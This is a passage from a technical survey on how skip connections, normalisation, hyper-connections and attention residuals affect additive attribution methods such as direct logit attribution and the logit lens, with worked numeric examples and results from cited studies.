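The number of terms in the final state depends on which layers have skip connections. If both the attention and MLP layers have them, there is one term for the embedding and one for each layer. If only the attention layers have them, each MLP replaces the whole state, so the last MLP's output is the only term. If only the MLPs have them, the final state is the sum of the last attention layer's output and the last MLP's output.

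We can't infer from how well a network learns whether an additive decomposition will be informative. The 10M model with skip connections only around attention came close to the full model, yet direct logit attribution would assign its entire output to the last MLP. The decomposition of the model with skip connections only around the MLPs has one more term, but that model learned far less. For comparison, guessing evenly among the 65 characters in the Shakespeare text would give a loss of about 4.17.

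Babariya also tested why keeping the attention skip connections helped. When each token could attend only to itself, the loss rose to 2.491. Letting each token also attend to the previous one in each attention layer lowered the loss to 1.570, so most of the benefit depended on nearby tokens exchanging information.

The losses are somewhat uncertain, though this does not affect the count of terms. In Babariya's first implementation, the model with only the attention skip connections did no better than the one with neither. A later attempt to reproduce the better result in another environment gave an average loss of 2.591 with wide variation, and he did not find the cause. The final figures for the two partial designs come from repeated runs with different random seeds, but those for the model with neither come from single runs.

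### The rank of internal states

Plain transformers may also lose information that residual ones keep. In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) trained 48 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, half of them without skip connections. For each layer, they computed the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the states use. If the states vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, the effective rank is 10.

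| Blocks | Accuracy with skip connections | Accuracy without | Effective rank with | Effective rank without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76.2% | 68.0% | 72.7 | 29.7 |
| 6 | 72.3% | 62.8% | 71.2 | 22.9 |
| 9 | 77.2% | 49.2% | 75.1 | 13.5 |

The ranks are for the deepest block, and all figures are averages over eight runs. In the nine-block plain networks, the effective rank fell from 39.7 after the first block to 11.3 after the seventh, while in the residual networks it rose from 57.7 to about 77. Two of the eight deepest plain networks collapsed to a single direction and classified images at chance, which lowers the averages in the last row.

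When a plain layer drops a direction, no later layer can use it, and neither can the readout. But suppose an early layer produces something that resembles the readout direction for a category, and a later layer drops it. If credits are based on differences between successive states, the two layers receive large credits of opposite sign, although the readout never uses that information. Erasure can have the same result in a residual network, but there a later block has to write the negative of what an earlier block added, whereas a plain layer only has to omit the information from its output.

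Low rank may still result more from how these networks were trained than from their lack of skip connections. In a larger set of experiments on MLPs, Gowda and Mittal found that 43.6% of plain networks and 8.5% of residual ones collapsed to a single direction, mostly by the first recorded step of training. The starting weights therefore explain much of the collapse, and *Cutting the Skip* provides better ones. Low rank also doesn't always mean failure, since one plain convolutional network reached 90% accuracy with an effective rank of about 10 in its narrowest layer.

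### An additive readout without residual blocks

A recent image generator has an exact sum at the end of an encoder with no skip connections around its attention and MLP layers. Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, worked with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in steps. An encoder extracts features from the noisy image, and a decoder uses them to remove noise. The researchers took the skip connections out of the encoder's blocks, but gave the decoder the sum of all their outputs:

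Z = H₀ + H₁ + … + Hₙ

where H₀ is the embedded image and each later H is computed from the one before. In a residual encoder, the terms after H₀ are what each block adds to the state. Here they are complete states.

Summing the states at the end makes the layers share coordinates, just as skip connections would. Take the plain network from the relabelling example, with states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 2), and let it output their sum, (6, 5). The readout (1, 0) gives 6, with credits of 1, 3 and 2. Swapping the two entries of the middle state and adjusting the next layer now changes the sum to (4, 7) and the readout to 4. Renumbering a single layer therefore changes the function, so the credits don't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbering.

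Additive attribution therefore needs an additive path from each component to the readout. Residual blocks, which have the form x + f(x), are the usual way to provide one, but not the only way. In this model the sum goes into a decoder, which is another neural network, so the terms are exact contributions to the decoder's input but not to the finished image.

To evaluate the features, a linear classifier was trained on each encoder block and on the encoder's output. For the residual encoders, accuracy at the output was 7.8 or 4.7 percentage points below the best block, depending on model size. For the plain encoders, the drop was only 1.2 or 1.1 points. Image quality also improved. The classifier results show what a trained classifier can extract, but not how much each term of the sum matters to the decoder.

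### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have applied direct logit attribution or the logit lens to matched networks with and without skip connections. Suitable networks exist or would be easy to train. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* describes 24-layer language models of both kinds, trained on the same data, and its code is public.

A researcher could record each layer's logit lens reading, its credit and the effect of ablating it, then repeat the measurements on networks trained from different random seeds. In the plain network, a layer's credit would have to come from the difference between successive states. The two networks would not compute the same function, so the test should compare how well each method predicts the effects of ablation within each network, not the credits themselves.

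If additive attribution depends on skip connections, the logit lens output should become gradually more readable with depth in the residual network, but stay unreadable until near the end in the plain one. Attributions should also vary much more between random seeds in the plain network. Readable intermediate states in the plain network would count against this view, because they would mean that training aligns the coordinates of different layers without skip connections. The starting weights could affect the result, since layers initialized close to the identity matrix share coordinates from the start, unlike layers initialized as random rotations.

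People who doubt that additive terms are causal contributions would expect the residual network's credits to predict total effects poorly, even if its intermediate states are readable. A close match between credits and total effects across many components and prompts would weaken their case. The plain network is a weaker test because it has no path that carries an early layer's output past the later layers.

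Supporters of derivative-based methods would expect a state multiplied by its derivative to predict the effect of small changes about equally well in both networks. The prediction is less certain for the Jacobian lens, which averages derivatives across prompts, because a plain network has no identity term that survives the averaging. If the lens worked only on the residual network, derivatives on single prompts would still carry over to plain networks, but averaged derivatives would not.

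## How normalisation and the readout change the attribution

Skip connections determine which terms make up the final state of a residual network, but the attribution to each term also depends on the readout. Direct logit attribution holds the scale of the final normalisation fixed, even though removing a component would change that scale. A component with zero attribution can therefore still have a large effect on the output.

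### A component with no credit and a large effect

Suppose the final state is the sum of two components, a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 4). The readout divides the state by its length and takes the dot product with w = (1, 0). The state (3, 4) has length 5, so the logit is 3/5 = 0.6.

Direct logit attribution holds the length at 5. It credits 0.6 to a and 0 to b, because b has no part along w. But if we remove b and let the readout recompute the length, the state becomes (3, 0), with length 3, and the logit rises to 1.0. The direct effect of b is therefore 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. b lowers the logit because it makes the state longer, so dividing by the length shrinks everything else more. Removing a leaves (0, 4) and a logit of 0, so the direct effect of a is 0.6.

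A third option is to multiply each component by the derivative of the logit at the final state. This describes the effect of small changes. For example, making b 1% longer lowers the logit by about 0.004.

| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with w, no normalisation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Length held at 5 (direct logit attribution) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Removal, with the length recomputed (direct effect) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
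| Derivative at the final state times the component | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |

Only the credits computed with the length held fixed add up to the logit. The direct effects add up to 0.2. The derivative credits add up to zero because stretching the whole state does not change this readout's output.

### The size of the error in GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap between credits and direct effects in GPT-2. For a component with output c and a final state r, they compare

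credit = N_fixed(c) W

direct effect = N(r) W − N(r − c) W

where W is the output matrix, N is the final LayerNorm, and N_fixed is the same operation with the standard deviation σ saved from the actual run.

A little algebra shows how the two differ. Let L be the logit without any constant that comes from LayerNorm's offset, and let k be the old σ divided by the new one after removal. Then

direct effect = credit − (k − 1)(L − credit)

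The quantity L − credit is what all the other components contribute, and removing c multiplies it by k. In the example, removing b gives k = 5/3, so its direct effect is 0 − (2/3) × 0.6 = −0.4. When the logit is large compared with the credit, a small change in σ can make the direct effect very different from the credit. If a head has a credit of 0.1 towards a logit of 10, and removing it lowers σ by 1%, the remaining 9.9 becomes 9.9/0.99 = 10, so the logit does not change and the head's direct effect is zero.

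Baroni's team computed the credit and direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small for the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They defined the error as the average absolute difference between credit and direct effect, divided by the average absolute direct effect. The error was 49.07% in the original model, 57.85% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0% in a version they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. The zero follows from the formulas, because σ can no longer change when a head is removed.

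The first two figures have wide confidence intervals (30% to 66% and 39% to 75%), so they are not good evidence that fine-tuning makes the error worse. They also concern single logits, not the differences between logits that determine a model's predictions. The formula above also applies when L is a difference, which may be much smaller than either logit. The error in studies that use logit differences could therefore be well below 49%. An average error also doesn't show how often two heads would change places in a ranking.

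### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

The version without LayerNorm builds on Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024). He replaced σ, which the model normally computes for each token, with a constant averaged over a few prompts. Replacing it in every layer at once broke GPT-2 Small irreparably, but replacing it one layer at a time while fine-tuning the model worked and raised the loss by about 0.05. Heimersheim roughly estimates that one would expect the same difference in loss between a model with 117 million parameters and one with 93 million.

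The sudden replacement uses Heimersheim's constant, which is the same for nearly all tokens and changes the model's computation. Direct logit attribution leaves the computation unchanged, so the failure of the replacement is not evidence against this method.

Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, adding a term to the training loss that penalises differences in σ between positions. The table compares the loss of the model without LayerNorm with the lower loss of two models that kept it, the original and one with ordinary fine-tuning. OpenWebText is the fine-tuning data. The Pile is a broader collection of text, used here without sequences containing tokens absent from OpenWebText.

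| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText, with LayerNorm | OpenWebText, without | Filtered Pile, with LayerNorm | Filtered Pile, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.399 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of the XL model without LayerNorm was 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median loss hardly changed (1.09 compared with 1.01), so a very small number of sequences caused the increase. On those sequences, the model seems to have been extremely confident in wrong predictions.

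A researcher can calculate a head's direct effect exactly in a model without LayerNorm, but it may differ from the head's direct effect in the original model, because removing LayerNorm changes the model's internal states and attention. In GPT-2 Medium, the state at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, far more than at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that place at least 30% of their attention on the first token also falls, from 55.3% to 45.3%.

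Heimersheim took the small increase in loss as evidence that holding σ fixed in interpretability work probably does not hide important behaviour. The confidence neurons that Baroni and colleagues studied are an exception. These neurons in the last MLP write large vectors but change all logits by nearly the same amount, so their credit is close to zero once we subtract the average logit, like that of b in the example. They act by changing σ, which stretches or shrinks the differences between logits and so makes the model more or less confident.

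In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activation of any of the three strongest confidence neurons with its average increased the loss, but the same replacement had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. That model was also more confident overall, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling these neurons explains only part of this difference. Direct logit attribution would miss the neurons' effect in the original model because it holds the LayerNorm scale fixed, and the neurons act by changing that scale.

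Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching, a method based on derivatives, more accurate. Activation patching copies an internal state from the model's run on a prompt it completes correctly into its run on an altered prompt, and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change without the patched runs, by multiplying the difference between the two states by the derivative of the output with respect to that state. LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the errors in these estimates, because its derivative is zero along the direction of the state itself.

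Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching of the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small, using 480 prompts about who gave what to whom. Removing LayerNorm changed their measure of accuracy by an average of −0.026 across layers (standard deviation 0.082), so the estimates did not improve. Most of the error must come from other nonlinear operations such as attention and the MLPs. The final LayerNorm thus explains the whole gap between a component's credit and its direct effect, but little of the gap between a derivative and the result of a large intervention.

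### Models that rescale the state after every block

The repeated rescaling in a post-norm model doesn't prevent an exact decomposition, since dividing a sum by a number divides each of its terms by that number. If s₁ and s₂ are the divisors after two blocks, and we leave out LayerNorm's mean, gain and offset, the final state is

h₂ = h₀ / (s₁s₂) + f₁ / (s₁s₂) + f₂ / s₂

The starting state and the output of block one go through both divisions, but the output of block two goes through only one.

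Suppose the state starts at (3, 0), block one adds (0, 4), and block two outputs a copy of its input. In the post-norm model, the first normalisation turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Block two adds another (0.6, 0.8), and the second normalisation turns (1.2, 1.6) back into (0.6, 0.8). In a pre-norm model, block two also receives (0.6, 0.8), but it adds its output to the unnormalised state (3, 4). The final normalisation turns the sum, (3.6, 4.8), into (0.6, 0.8). With the readout (1, 0), the logit is 0.6 in both models.

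| Term | Output | Credit in the pre-norm model | Credit in the post-norm model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | (3, 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Block one | (0, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| Block two | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Logit | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The blocks write the same vectors in both models and the models give the same answer, but block two gets three times as much credit in the post-norm model. The credits are also misleading about what happens when a block is removed. Block two only lengthens the state, so removing it leaves the logit at 0.6 in either model, and its direct effect is zero. Block one gets no credit, but if we remove it from the post-norm model, keep block two's output fixed and recompute both divisors, the logit rises to about 0.89.

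*How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) derives the full version of this sum for BERT, a post-norm language model that produces a vector for each token in a text. It splits that vector into four terms, one each for the input embedding, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs, and all constants, including the means that LayerNorm subtracts. On real text, the four terms added up to BERT's vectors to within 10⁻⁷. Mickus and colleagues warn that the terms are not independent, because each LayerNorm divisor depends on the size of earlier states.

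They then measured the importance of a term t in the final vector e as

importance = (e · t) / (e · e)

The importances of the four terms add up to 1. This measure uses the final vector itself as the readout direction instead of a logit direction, which changes the result again. In the example with a and b, the normalised terms are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), so a has an importance of 0.36 and b has 0.64. By this measure b is the larger contributor, although it gets no credit towards the logit.

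In BERT, the MLPs had an importance of 0.4 or more in most layers, while the average for attention never exceeded 0.3. The input embedding dominated at first but fell to 0.045 by the last layer, and the constants made up as much as 23% of the output. Mickus and colleagues point out that part of the MLPs' lead probably comes from the order of operations. The MLP comes last in each layer, so its output is divided one time fewer than the attention output before it, and the two-block example shows how much a single division can matter.

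The decomposition can further divide an attention layer's output by source token, but it can't divide an MLP's output this way. The best linear fit to each MLP in BERT left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, address the related question of how much each input token contributes to a prediction. Their method keeps a separate vector for each token's contribution through all layers, then converts these vectors into values for the model's prediction. It therefore doesn't need a separate measure of a vector's importance, such as its length. They report that it consistently outperformed gradient-based and other vector-based methods on standard tests of faithfulness. This is a stronger claim than saying that the contributions add up, because an exact decomposition can still give a poor account of what the model relies on.

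### Reading a scan where the classifier reads it

The position of the readout can matter as much as its normalisation. State-space models make this easy to see, because they carry information along a sequence in a state that decays at each step:

hₛ = aₛhₛ₋₁ + vₛ

Here vₛ is the new information at step s and aₛ is the fraction of the old state that remains. Both depend on the input, but once the model has run they are known numbers. If we hold them fixed, the state after three steps is

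h₃ = a₃a₂v₁ + a₃v₂ + v₃

Suppose each step keeps half of the old state and adds new information, with values 4, 2 and 1. The state is then 4, 4 and 3. If the classifier reads the last state, each step contributes 1. If it reads the average of the states instead, the steps contribute 7/3, 1 and 1/3. Changing the readout raises the first step's share from a third to almost two thirds, although the recurrent computation is the same.

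*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) applies this to VideoMamba, a video classifier built from state-space blocks with skip connections between them. The model turns patches of each frame into tokens and adds one class token. The final classifier takes only the class token as input. Each block scans the sequence in both directions. The class token comes first in the forward scan, so it receives nothing from the video there, and last in the backward scan, so it receives information from every patch. *READ* therefore unrolls the backward scan to the class token, which gives one term for each patch in each block.

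These terms are contributions to a recurrent state, so the method still has to convert them into contributions to a logit through the residual stream. The obvious way is to use w, the classifier's row for the category after multiplication by the normalisation's gain. With the final scale held fixed, the dot products of w with the starting state and with the blocks' outputs add up to the logit, apart from a constant. But w is not the direction to which the logit is most sensitive. If r is the final state at the class token, the normalised logit and its derivative are

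G(r) = (w · r) / size(r)

∇G(r) = (w − (w · r̂) r̂) / size(r)

where size(r) is the root mean square of the entries of r, and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The subtraction removes the part of w that points along the state, because moving in that direction only makes the state longer or shorter. Over the range of logits that Trędowicz and colleagues observed, the removed part was 32% to 44% as long as w. A patch that only stretches the state would get credit from w and none from the derivative. Block two in the post-norm example is a component of this kind.

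Derivatives are reliable only for small changes, but the median block in VideoMamba moved the state by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. READ therefore averages the derivative over the straight line from the state before a block to the state after it. For a block with output m that changes the state from r to r + m,

(average of ∇G along the line) · m = G(r + m) − G(r)

The credit for a whole block is then the change in the normalised logit when the block's output is added to the stream, which is also the difference between two successive logit lens readings. The changes over all blocks add up to the final normalised logit minus its starting value. In a numerical check, the median relative error was less than one part in a million. Using the derivative at the final state instead of w gave a sum only 24% to 35% as large.

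If a = (3, 0) is the starting state and b = (0, 4) is the output of the only block, this rule gives b a credit of 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, which equals its direct effect. The two always agree for the last block, but they can differ for earlier ones. For an early block, the rule compares the readout before and after the block's output is added to the unfinished state, whereas the direct effect compares the readout of the final state with and without that output.

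### Tests of the readout direction

To compare readout directions, Trędowicz and colleagues used attributions to rank whole frames (temporal), patches within a frame (spatial) or all patches in the video together (joint). Starting with the highest-ranked, they restored these parts to a blanked video or deleted them from the original, and measured the probability of the predicted category. The score is the area under the restoration curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so a better ranking has a higher score. The table gives results for 2,000 clips each from Something-Something V2 (people handling objects) and Kinetics-400 (human actions in general).

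| Readout direction | Something-Something: temporal | spatial | joint | Kinetics: temporal | spatial | joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier row | 0.156 | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.130 | 0.396 | 0.414 |
| Derivative at the final state | 0.151 | 0.360 | 0.384 | 0.144 | 0.420 | 0.439 |
| Derivative averaged over each block | 0.154 | 0.364 | 0.390 | 0.144 | 0.433 | 0.452 |

The averaged derivative did better than the classifier row in every comparison except the temporal one on Something-Something, where the difference was negligible. The gains were modest, but the two methods differed only in the direction used. This is the most direct evidence here that accounting for normalisation makes attributions better at predicting the effect of deletion.

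The finished maps no longer sum exactly to any quantity. READ moves some credit between neighbouring patches to undo the mixing from the convolution that precedes the scan, keeps only the 96 channels with the largest weights in each block, and lowers the score of patches on which blocks or channels disagree. These steps helped on Kinetics-400, but on Something-Something they lowered the temporal score from 0.174 to 0.154, so the simpler version without them ranked frames better there.

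READ also treats the skip connections as the only route from a block to the classifier, so it ignores how later blocks transform the output of earlier ones. In addition, it holds the gate values fixed, so it does not trace how earlier patches influenced them. The researchers tested the role of the gate, which multiplies each channel of the scan's output, on only 40 pairs of clips per dataset. When they ran one clip through the model with gate values from the second, the predicted category became that of the second clip for 88% of pairs on Something-Something and 92% on Kinetics-400. When they transplanted the scan's coefficients instead, the category changed in this way for at most 2% of pairs. They conclude that READ keeps the part of the block that decides the category, because its weights include the gate values.

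### The bias towards the first frame

In VideoMamba's backward scan, the patches of the first frame come immediately before the class token. Their contributions have had the least time to decay, so a method that accumulates magnitudes along the scan tends to favour the first frame regardless of its content. The next table compares READ with MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for Mamba models. The last column shows how often the first frame received the highest score, which would happen by chance in 6.2% of clips on the first two datasets and 3.1% on COIN, a collection of instructional videos.

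| Dataset | Method | Temporal | Spatial | Joint | First frame ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.451 | 0.474 | 35.7% |
| Something-Something | READ | 0.154 | 0.364 | 0.390 | 6.7% |
| Kinetics-400 | MambaLRP | 0.139 | 0.536 | 0.547 | 67.0% |
| Kinetics-400 | READ | 0.144 | 0.433 | 0.452 | 28.0% |
| COIN | MambaLRP | 0.253 | 0.564 | 0.610 | 12.7% |
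| COIN | READ | 0.298 | 0.467 | 0.547 | 3.7% |

These figures are for the middle of three model sizes. MambaLRP had better spatial and joint scores on all three datasets. READ ranked frames better on Kinetics-400 and COIN, but with the smallest model it fell behind on those datasets too. COIN marks when each step of a procedure takes place, and READ's highest-ranked frame fell within the marked step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on model size. The range was 47% to 50% for MambaLRP and 44% to 52% for random scores.

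Videos of pure noise separate the effect of a frame's position from that of its content. On 40 such clips with the Something-Something model, the correlation between a frame's score and its place in the video was −0.72 for MambaLRP, so earlier frames scored higher. For READ it was 0.07, about the same as random scores. With the Kinetics model, READ kept some of the bias (−0.29, against −0.51 for MambaLRP). Much of the improvement comes from the readout direction, since replacing it with the derivative at the final state moved READ's correlations to −0.30 with Something-Something and −0.40 with Kinetics. READ also divides each frame's score by the square root of an estimate of how much could reach the classifier from that frame, which by design reduces the first frame's advantage.

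Attribution scores that favour the first frame can be correct, because the model may depend more on that frame if its information decays less. Removing a positional bias from the scores improves them only if the model does not have the same bias. On Something-Something, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest five times as often as READ did, yet it better predicted the effect of deleting frames.

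### Adding up and predicting removal

With normalisation in the readout, no set of credits can always add up to the logit and also match the effect of removing each component. In the first example, removing a lowers the logit by 0.6 and removing b raises it by 0.4. Credits that match these effects are 0.6 and −0.4, which add up to 0.2, but the logit is 0.6. Researchers have to choose between the two properties based on their purpose.

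A researcher needs parts that sum to the whole to report what share of a logit came from attention, or to split one head's contribution among the words it attended to. Holding σ fixed gives such parts in both pre-norm and post-norm models. The resulting shares describe the composition of the final state, and a component can have a large share even if removing it would leave the output unchanged.

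Choosing which heads to prune, edit or identify as the cause of a behaviour requires credits that predict the effect of removing them. For the readout alone, the right measure is the direct effect with σ recomputed, which takes little compute because it only repeats the last step. If later components may cancel a component's output or compensate for its loss, only the total effect is adequate. Derivatives are best for predicting small adjustments, such as a slight change in the strength of one component.

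*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* shows that a simple credit can be useful when researchers check it against removal. The method looks for heads that find an answer in a long text that does not state it word for word. It multiplies what a head writes by the output matrix's row for the answer, then compares the credit from the relevant passage with the credit from the rest of the text. The paper acknowledges that contributions cannot be separated exactly after the final normalisation, and replaces the derivative of that step with the identity. It argues that the omitted factor is close to a rescaling that affects all heads alike. The division by size(r) is such a rescaling, but the derivative also removes whatever a head writes along the direction of the state, and heads can differ in how much they write along it.

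Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads together in the language model Qwen3-8B lowered a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best competing method lowered it to 0.292, and disabling random heads had little effect. The size of a head's contribution to the answer's logit did not alone explain these results, since heads that contributed strongly from irrelevant parts of the text were no more important than random ones.

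The scores were much less reliable for single heads. When the researchers patched heads one at a time and ranked them by the effect, the top ten shared only two heads with the top ten by score on Qwen3-8B, and three on Gemma-3-12B. Some high-scoring heads on Gemma-3-12B were in the first layer, where patching had no notable effect. Their outputs may resemble the answer without affecting it, or other heads may compensate when one is changed. The researchers could not distinguish these explanations with this experiment. On Gemma-3-27B, selecting 20 heads using only where they attend gave a more damaging set than selecting them by logit credit.

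## Transformers with several residual streams or weighted residual sums

In 2026, several developers released large language models whose skip connections do more than add a layer's output to its input. Some of these models keep several residual streams and mix them at every attention and MLP layer. Others give each layer a weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. In both designs, a layer's output can still reach the readout by addition, but the model multiplies it along the way by learned weights that depend on the input.

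### Hyper-connections

A model with hyper-connections has n parallel streams, usually four, each as wide as an ordinary residual stream. If we stack the streams as the rows of a matrix X, a layer updates them by

X′ = BX + C f(AX)

A is a row of n weights that combines the streams into the layer's input vector. C is a column of n weights that sets how much of the layer's output goes into each stream, and B is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams. The model computes all three partly from the current state, so they differ from token to token. With one stream and all three equal to 1, the rule becomes the usual h + f(h).

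Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that unrestricted mixing makes large models unstable. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps, and the B matrices of successive layers together amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes every B approximately doubly stochastic, with no negative entries and with rows and columns that each sum to about 1. The streams can then exchange content while their total stays about the same.

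Most of the benefit comes from mixing. In preliminary tests of the original design, B alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding learned versions of A and C brought the total reduction to only 0.027. Developers therefore have little reason to give up mixing to make a model easier to decompose.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the whole V4 series uses mHC. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer successor that uses a variant called Single-Pass mHC.

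### A layer's output after mixing

With several streams, whatever a layer writes passes through the mixing matrices of all later layers before it reaches the readout. Let r be a row of n numbers that says how much of each stream the readout uses. If we hold the A, B and C of the actual run fixed, the final state is

r Bₙ … B₁ X₀ + m₁f₁ + m₂f₂ + … + mₙfₙ, where mᵢ = r Bₙ … Bᵢ₊₁ Cᵢ

Here n counts the layers. Each mᵢ is a single number because the matrices mix streams with each other but not the entries within a stream. It therefore changes the strength of a layer's output but not its direction. If the scale of the final normalisation is also held fixed, the layer's credit is mᵢ times its ordinary direct logit attribution.

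As an example of mixing, suppose two streams each hold a single number. A layer writes 4 to the first stream and nothing to the second, and each later layer mixes the streams using the matrix with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75).

| Later mixings | First stream | Second stream | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 4 |

After two mixings, a readout that adds the streams still receives 4, but one that takes only the first stream receives 2.5. With the first-stream readout, the credit for the same write falls towards 2 as more layers follow it, so a layer near the end would get up to twice the credit of one near the beginning. The mHC update rule does not determine r, so a researcher has to get it from the model's code.

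Without the constraint, even the sum can change. If the rows were (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the total from the write of 4 would be 6 after one mixing and 9 after two.

The constraint in mHC is also only approximate. The model rescales the columns and then the rows of each B, and repeats this 20 times. Because the rows are rescaled last, each row adds up to 1, but the columns may not quite, and the sum of the streams depends on the columns. Xie and colleagues measured a maximum combined gain of about 1.6 over many layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. At that gain, a write of 4 would count as 6.4 in a summed readout. Multiplying the recorded matrices avoids this error.

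A researcher also has to include C, because credits from different layers would otherwise be hard to compare. In mHC, each entry of C lies between 0 and 2, so a layer in a four-stream model can add between zero and eight times its output to the total.

As in the single-stream case, all streams at all depths must use the same coordinates, because B adds one stream to another entry by entry. The numbering of the streams, however, can change between layers. If we swap streams one and two after any layer and adjust the neighbouring A, B and C to match, the model computes the same function. Unlike renumbering the hidden units of a plain network, this swap doesn't affect a layer's credit, because it cancels inside mᵢ, but "stream one" may refer to different things at different depths.

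### Mixing that depends on the input

Holding the mixing matrices fixed is an assumption, much like holding the final σ fixed. Removing a layer's output changes the state, and the model would compute different matrices from the new state.

Suppose two streams hold −1 and 5, and a first layer adds 3 to the first stream, giving (2, 5). A second layer leaves the streams in place if the first is positive and swaps them otherwise. Keeping and swapping are both doubly stochastic operations. If the readout takes the first stream, the logit is 2, and the decomposition attributes −1 to the starting state and 3 to the first layer. Without the first layer, the state is (−1, 5), the second layer swaps the streams to (5, −1), and the logit is 5. Removing the first layer therefore raises the logit by 3, although the decomposition gives that layer a contribution of +3.

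A real model changes its mixing smoothly, so a complete swap exaggerates the problem. The result also depends on the readout. If the readout adds the two streams, the logit is 7 with the layer and 4 without it, so the drop of 3 equals the credit. When each column of B sums to exactly 1, mixing cannot change the sum of the streams, whatever the input. That sum then behaves like an ordinary residual stream in which each layer's output is multiplied by the total of the entries in its C. Mixing can then affect the output only by changing later layers' inputs or how strongly those layers write.

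### Attention residuals

In a pre-norm transformer, the residual stream grows with depth, so each layer makes up a smaller share of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the plain sum with attention over depth, which weights the outputs of earlier layers at the same position instead of weighting different positions in the text.

González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, set out the rule for the full version. Let v₀ be the embedding and vᵢ the output of layer i. The input to layer l is

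aₗ = αₗ₀v₀ + αₗ₁v₁ + … + αₗ,ₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

and each weight is a share of a total:

αₗᵢ = exp(qₗ · N(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(qₗ · N(vⱼ))

The query qₗ is a learned vector that is the same for every input, but the weights still depend on the input because the outputs vᵢ do. Normalising vᵢ inside the exponential prevents an output from gaining weight just because it has a large norm.

Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so the block version groups consecutive layers and stores only the sum of each group's outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes each layer as attending to the embedding, the sums of the completed groups, and the running sum of its own group.

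Kimi (2026) describes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as built on attention residuals. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex reports using the same design in a smaller model with open weights.

This rule covers the inputs to layers, not the readout. Suppose the readout also mixes the sources, using a query of its own. With the weights held fixed, the final state is then a weighted sum of the sources, and the credit of layer i is

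credit = α_out × (w · vᵢ)

where α_out is the readout's weight on that layer or its group, and w is the readout direction. All layers in a group share one weight, so the sum still splits exactly into single layers. This is simpler than hyper-connections, where the multiplier is a product of many matrices.

The logit lens is harder to carry over. In an ordinary transformer, the state after layer l contains everything that later layers will receive from earlier ones at that position. With attention residuals, the mixture aₗ goes only into layer l, and the next layer makes a new mixture from the stored sources. Applying the output matrix to aₗ would therefore decode a vector that only layer l uses. A closer equivalent would apply the readout's own query to the sources available so far, but the weights would change with each new source because they must sum to 1.

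### Removing one source from a weighted mixture

Because the sources compete for weight, the direct effect of each one is also ambiguous. Suppose the readout mixes three sources whose dot products with the readout direction are 2, 8 and 4. The exponentials of their scores are 4, 2 and 2, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Ignoring the final normalisation, the logit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the second source contributes 2 of that. There are at least three ways to remove that source at the readout.

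| Removal of the second source | Weights | Logit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero, keep the weights | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Set it to zero, recompute the weights | 0.57, 0.14, 0.29 | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Exclude it and rescale the other weights | 0.67, none, 0.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

With the second method, the readout still gives the source a seventh of the weight, because a vector of zeros has a score of 0 and the exponential of 0 is 1. Only the first method agrees with the credit, because it keeps the weights used to calculate the credit.

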